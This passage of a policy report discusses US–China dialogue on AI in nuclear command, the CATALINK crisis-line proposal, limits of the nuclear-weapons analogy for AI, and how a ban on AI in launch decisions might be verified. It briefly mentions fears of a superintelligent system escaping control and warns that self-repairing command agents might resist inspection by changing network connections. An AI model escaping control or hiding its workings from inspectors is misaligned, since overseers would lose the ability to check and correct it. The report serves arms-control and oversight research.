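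Competition limits how far such talks can go. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. When Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding, he also called for American laboratories to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

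### Unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Track 2 talks involve only experts outside government, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials. The participants, who include retired officers and former diplomats, have discussed limits on military AI and tried to agree on what basic terms mean. The dialogue began several years before the US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI.

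Such experts can discuss ideas that officials would hesitate to raise, because their suggestions won't be mistaken for government offers. They can also bring together people who rarely meet. At a February 2026 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants complained that policymakers often do not know what current models can do and that AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations. The report proposes regular Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings as one way to close this gap.

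American and Chinese experts could usefully go through cases like the four above and draft a shared definition of human control. They could ask, for example, whether an officer must be able to see the raw sensor data behind an AI's warning. But they could not promise that either military would follow the definition, and their work would affect nuclear risk only if officials adopted it. They usually could not discuss how either military's warning systems work, and Chinese participants may have little freedom to depart from their government's position.

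### Crisis lines and CATALINK

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In a crisis, American officials have often had trouble getting Beijing to answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. His ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

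One reason is that Chinese officers have little authority to discuss a crisis before the party leadership has settled on a position. Beijing also treats military contact as a sign of good relations and withholds it to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists add that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to operate closer to China, because a collision would seem less dangerous.

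CATALINK, a proposal from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, would connect the leaders of several nuclear-armed states through simple devices with openly published designs. Each government could inspect the devices for tampering. Messages could travel by several routes, so leaders could still communicate after an attack had destroyed some of those routes.

This would not have helped in 2001 or 2023, when the equipment worked and China chose not to talk. It could help once a war had damaged ordinary networks, or if leaders feared that an AI-generated voice was impersonating their counterpart. CATALINK could also provide one benefit Panda sees in self-healing NC3, the ability to negotiate an end to a nuclear war, without giving AI agents access to the networks that carry launch orders.

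Whether Beijing answers depends more on routine. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the same institute call for a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Regular test calls and low-level incident reports would give Chinese officials practice, and might get them standing permission to answer. China could still cut off these contacts in a dispute over Taiwan, as it did with the arms control consultations in 2024.

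### Panda's recommendations

Panda's proposals mostly concern parts of the nuclear system that the human-control statement doesn't cover. In the November 2026 memo on self-healing NC3, he recommends that Washington help establish a norm against interfering with NC3, discourage rivals from fielding untested agents, and study where agents are least risky. In an essay for the February 2026 roundtable, he called for wider reliability checks on personnel.

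The norm would address a danger that exists with or without AI. A government that finds an intruder in its command network may fear that an attack is about to begin, and may launch while it still can. Both countries would benefit if each left the other's network alone. But American strategy includes threatening an opponent's nuclear forces, and disrupting the orders to those forces is one way to stop them. Vaddi similarly says that countries might agree in calmer times to leave each other's submarines alone, but that the United States would not want to give up its ability to find them in a nuclear war. A norm limited to peacetime and conventional war would restrict Washington less and would still apply when an intrusion is most likely to be misread. Its main weakness is that spying on a network and preparing to attack it can look identical, so each side would have to trust the other's intentions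 or find some way to check compliance.

Discouraging China from deploying untested agents is a sensible aim, but Washington has few ways to achieve it. With little effort, it could share examples of how agents fail, which might persuade Chinese engineers who already have doubts. Threats would work badly because the United States could not easily tell whether China had deployed an agent, let alone how well China had tested it. American restraint would make the argument more convincing, but given recent US policy, Beijing could reasonably ask why it should wait. In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) found that the US government had no guidance to manage or limit the integration of AI into NC3. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy to speed up military use of the technology.

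Studying lower-risk uses is the easiest proposal to act on because the United States can do it alone. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable began this study by dividing nuclear work into eight areas, including research, maintenance, communications and decision-making. Participants thought that AI in research might be less risky, and that AI supporting decisions could be extremely risky. The report suggests beginning with tasks such as maintenance, logistics and searching for software vulnerabilities, where a failure would be easier to manage. It also recommends that agencies require new tests and approval before a tool moves to a more sensitive job. This boundary matters a great deal for agents, because a series of upgrades that each look minor could turn a program that reports a broken communications link into one that repairs the link, and then into one that decides how launch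 orders travel.

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program vets people who handle nuclear weapons or work in nuclear command. Panda proposes expanding it as AI spreads into command systems, citing reports that interacting with AI has changed some people's behaviour. He concedes that the existing program has had lapses. Wider checks could identify an officer who had become dependent on a chatbot or had begun to trust it over colleagues, and they would not require China's cooperation.

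Reliability checks would do less to prevent ordinary mistakes. The analyst whose chatbot error nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship worked outside the nuclear force, and nothing in the public account suggests that a check would have flagged the analyst. Vetting would not remove automation bias either. To catch such mistakes, the military would need to train staff on realistic machine failures and require someone to check the original evidence before an AI-written assessment reaches a commander.

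## AI as a subject for arms control

A US–China agreement could limit AI itself, for instance by capping the computing power that companies may use to train a model. It could also ban a single military use of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons. In either case, each government would want to know that the other was keeping its word. Many writers look to nuclear history for help with this, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. Panda thinks nuclear history has useful lessons about verification, the agreed means of judging whether others are keeping a commitment, but he is more doubtful about the rest of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI.

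### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. Panda questioned such comparisons in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable. He returned to the subject that September in a *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Christopher LaRoche, a fellow in the same Carnegie programme.

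IAEA inspections can work because bombs need rare materials. As Panda notes, only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and physics largely determines how much of either is needed. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity". Its inspectors account for a country's material and look for losses on that scale.

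Some proposed AI treaties would count computing power, or compute, in a similar way. Panda objects that it is much harder to say how much compute makes a model dangerous, because data, training methods and system design matter too. Better methods would also weaken a fixed cap over time. Suppose a treaty sets the cap just below what a dangerous model needs, and developers then halve the compute required every year. After three years, such a model needs only an eighth as much, so anyone can train it legally. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but physics limits how far they can reduce the amount.

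AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies develop, make and sell most of the world's compute, whereas states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programmes. A president can make promises about the country's own missiles, but a promise about AI means little if the government doesn't know what its companies are training. This supports LaRoche and Panda's view that countries should govern AI at home before creating international frameworks.

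AI may also have no "Hiroshima moment". The bombing of Hiroshima and the American announcement that followed showed the world that nuclear weapons existed. Their spread was harder to detect. In 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test, but analysts disagreed about their cause, and President Harry Truman apparently remained sceptical well after that. Panda's paper for the Federation of American Scientists warns that news of an AI breakthrough might also spread slowly. AI might instead improve step by step and change warfare over a long period, as electricity and aviation did. Treaty drafters would then lack a clear dividing line. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and no comparable event separates countries with dangerous AI from the rest.

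Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to seek them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members agree to work towards disarmament. Panda calls finding a similar bargain for AI "a tall task". The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and wants to keep its lead, so it has little interest in sharing its best technology. Many other countries can already download capable models for free, which makes access to AI a weaker reward for restraint. It is also unclear what the leading AI powers would give up.

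*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. However, most of Panda's objections apply to a worldwide treaty on AI in general. A US–China ban on one use of AI in nuclear forces would avoid several of them, because it would bind the two governments that own those forces and would not require measuring a model's capabilities. The difficulty would be checking compliance.

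### Two kinds of verification

Panda and James McKeon, who has also worked on nuclear weapons issues, wrote in September 2026 that AI specialists often mix up two kinds of verification. In the IAEA's kind, international inspectors work inside a state to check that a civilian programme is civilian, and they try to detect any diversion of material in time for others to react. AI writers usually apply this model to the compute a country uses to train and run models.

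In arms control, by contrast, rivals agree on restrictions and then judge from what they observe whether the other side is complying. Their methods vary widely. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory. The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead uses stations around the world to detect explosions from a distance.

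A cap on civilian training would probably need verification like the IAEA's, while a limit on military AI would need the kind used in arms control treaties. The difference matters politically because an AI company might accept inspections by an international agency, but the Chinese military would have to let Americans examine systems it might use against them.

Panda and McKeon say that technology has limited nuclear verification in the past, but that the main obstacles have been political. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a dispute between Washington and Moscow in early 1963 over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The Americans, who feared cheating, wanted at least seven, and the Soviets, who feared spying, offered three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which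 each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but did not ban underground tests.

### Lessons for AI

Panda and McKeon's first lesson is to avoid worst-case thinking. Governments find this hard when a technology could do enormous harm. The United States never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Russia and China fear an American one today. With AI, the dominant fears are that a superintelligent system will escape control or that a rival will cross an important threshold first.

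In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, said verification is effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. This standard is more practical than demanding proof against every conceivable form of cheating, since a government that did so would never sign a treaty. By Nitze's standard, a treaty can tolerate a few hidden missiles when both sides have thousands, but much less if the violation is a single program that controls a whole nuclear force.

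Their second lesson is that definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical. The INF Treaty covered missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried, so inspectors did not have to establish whether a missile was nuclear. An AI agreement would need an equally practical boundary. The term "military AI" could include a program that schedules aircraft repairs but exclude a simple automatic launch system that uses no machine learning.

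Panda and McKeon also recommend assembling technical advisers, and doing preparatory technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of seismologists began work in Geneva in 1976 and ran trials of a shared monitoring network, so much of the technical groundwork existed when governments finally negotiated a complete ban in the 1990s. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) similarly finds that early research could make later agreements easier by reducing their cost and the security worries they raise. The advisers would need to know both machine learning and nuclear operations, a combination that participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable found rare.

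Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange and want the AI and nuclear communities to talk to each other more. Such an exchange could go further than the Track 2 talks between outside experts if the two sides tested inspection methods together, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect for 16 years. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and the two governments disagreed about how to measure them. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers. But the strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb, so analysts who do not know the local geology can misjudge the size of the explosion. The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX,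 in which technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. This method required foreign technicians to work at the test site.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests, and they compared the two methods. Soviet scientists took part in a test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and Americans in one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the procedures mattered less than the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to Steiger (2019), in *Joint Verification Experiment*.

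The precedent supports Panda and McKeon's advice to involve scientists early, but the scientists of 1988 had advantages that AI experts lack. Their governments had agreed on a limit 14 years earlier, relations were improving, and they had to measure only one physical quantity, the size of an explosion. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also had an exchange in the 1990s, covering arms control and the protection of nuclear material. It collapsed amid a congressional committee's accusations that China had stolen American weapon designs.

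An AI exchange could reduce that risk by using mock systems. One team could build an imitation command network with a hidden function that sends launch orders without human approval. The other team would try to find it using only methods that both governments might accept on real equipment. Britain and Norway did something similar with an imitation nuclear warhead. Their detector measured the object's radiation but showed only a green or red light, so inspectors could confirm what the object was without learning how it was made.

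### A ban on AI in launch decisions

If the United States and China turned the 2024 human-control statement into a binding ban on systems that can launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, the ban would have to cover all automation. A fully automatic version of the Soviet Dead Hand would need no AI, so a ban on "AI" would leave it legal. The drafters would also have to decide how much software may do after a leader has given the order. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes for the Arms Control Association that AI must never replace human judgment in either authorizing or executing a launch, which is stricter than a rule about the decision alone.

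Inspectors could look for evidence in several places:

| What they would examine | What it could show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Launch exercises | Whether people have to act before a launch | How fast the forces can fire |
| Software and logs | Whether a program can send an order by itself | How the system judges warnings, and flaws that hackers could use |
| Wiring and launch equipment | Whether software can reach the weapons without human action | The layout of command posts |
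| Warhead storage | Whether crews must fit warheads before a launch | Targets for a counterforce attack |

Software is the hardest of these to inspect. A program that advises officers and one that launches missiles might differ by a single setting that determines whether the output goes to a screen or to the weapons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that countries first agree on what to share from a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), code, training data and logs. Inspectors could then record the approved software's digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered the file. But the fingerprint would cover only the machines they inspected, at the time of the inspection.

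Cryptography could protect some of the secrets. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. China could, for example, run thousands of simulated crises through its command software and prove that none produced a launch order without human approval. American inspectors would see the results but not the code. They would still not know whether the tested software was the version in use, whether it would behave the same way outside the tests, or whether a second system existed.

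Monitoring compute would not fill this gap, because a program that triggers a launch could run on one ordinary computer. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on AI development that uses thousands of chips, which would be hard to hide.

Software can also be changed quickly, which makes violations harder for inspectors to catch. Suppose inspectors visit on 12 random days a year and recognize any violation they see. If a country needs 180 days to build a banned missile, the inspectors have a better than 99.9% chance of arriving while the work is under way. If it installs banned software for three days during a crisis, their chance of arriving in time is about 9%. A government could also refuse visits during the crisis, when automation would be most tempting.

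It would therefore be better to inspect things that take longer to change. The treaty could require people at each launch site to turn keys that no network can operate, and replacing this equipment would mean work at many sites. Keeping most of China's warheads in storage, as China probably does now, would be a stronger safeguard than any promise about code, because no software can launch a warhead before a crew has fitted it to a missile. But to verify this, China would have to reveal where it stores them, which would make a first strike easier, and the safeguard would disappear if China loaded its new silos so that it could launch on warning.

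Self-repairing command networks would make verification even harder. Panda warns that operators might be unable to check the agents in their own network. Foreign inspectors would have less access, so they would be unlikely to do better, especially if the agents changed the network's connections after each visit.

### Is there more room for agreement?

In November 2026, Perry World House argued that AI's role in nuclear forces might offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear issues. Concern about military AI has created some momentum for cooperation, while traditional arms control has stalled. The institute concedes that fast-changing technology, governments' wish to keep their options open and the role of private companies cause problems, but calls them "frequently overstated". Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years.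 Much of AI is commercial, so its testing standards are already partly public, and governments could refer to them without discussing classified programmes.

Biden and Xi made the human-control statement while China was refusing to hold arms control consultations, which is good evidence for this view. But the statement required no inspections, so it is weak evidence for anything more ambitious. The point about slow adoption is persuasive for a country that has not yet built the sensors and communications an automated launch system needs. But once a military has connected an advisory program to those systems, it could give the program more authority very quickly. Public standards might help the two countries agree on how to test warning software for false alarms, but the standards would not show which software either country had installed.

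Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions*, warned that bringing AI into high-level nuclear talks could backfire. A vague debate about AI could take up scarce meeting time, and a dispute over chips could disrupt progress on simpler measures, such as notification of missile tests.

Perry World House and Panda disagree less than they appear to. The institute accepts that domestic politics and doubts about whether rivals will keep their promises are still obstacles, and many of the measures it might propose would need little or no inspection. Panda's claim is about robust verification. Harack partly supports him, finding that detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons face severe political challenges. But politics only partly explains why a launch ban would be hard to verify. Even if two governments trusted each other enough to open their command posts,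 they could not prove that no other copy of a program existed.

The United States and China could still agree on a definition, try out inspections on mock systems and protect the physical steps that only people can carry out. It may soon become clearer whether Beijing would accept even limited access. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing for Americans and Chinese to visit each other's nuclear sites. Such visits would probably reveal little about software, but they would give both militaries some practice hosting a rival's inspectors.
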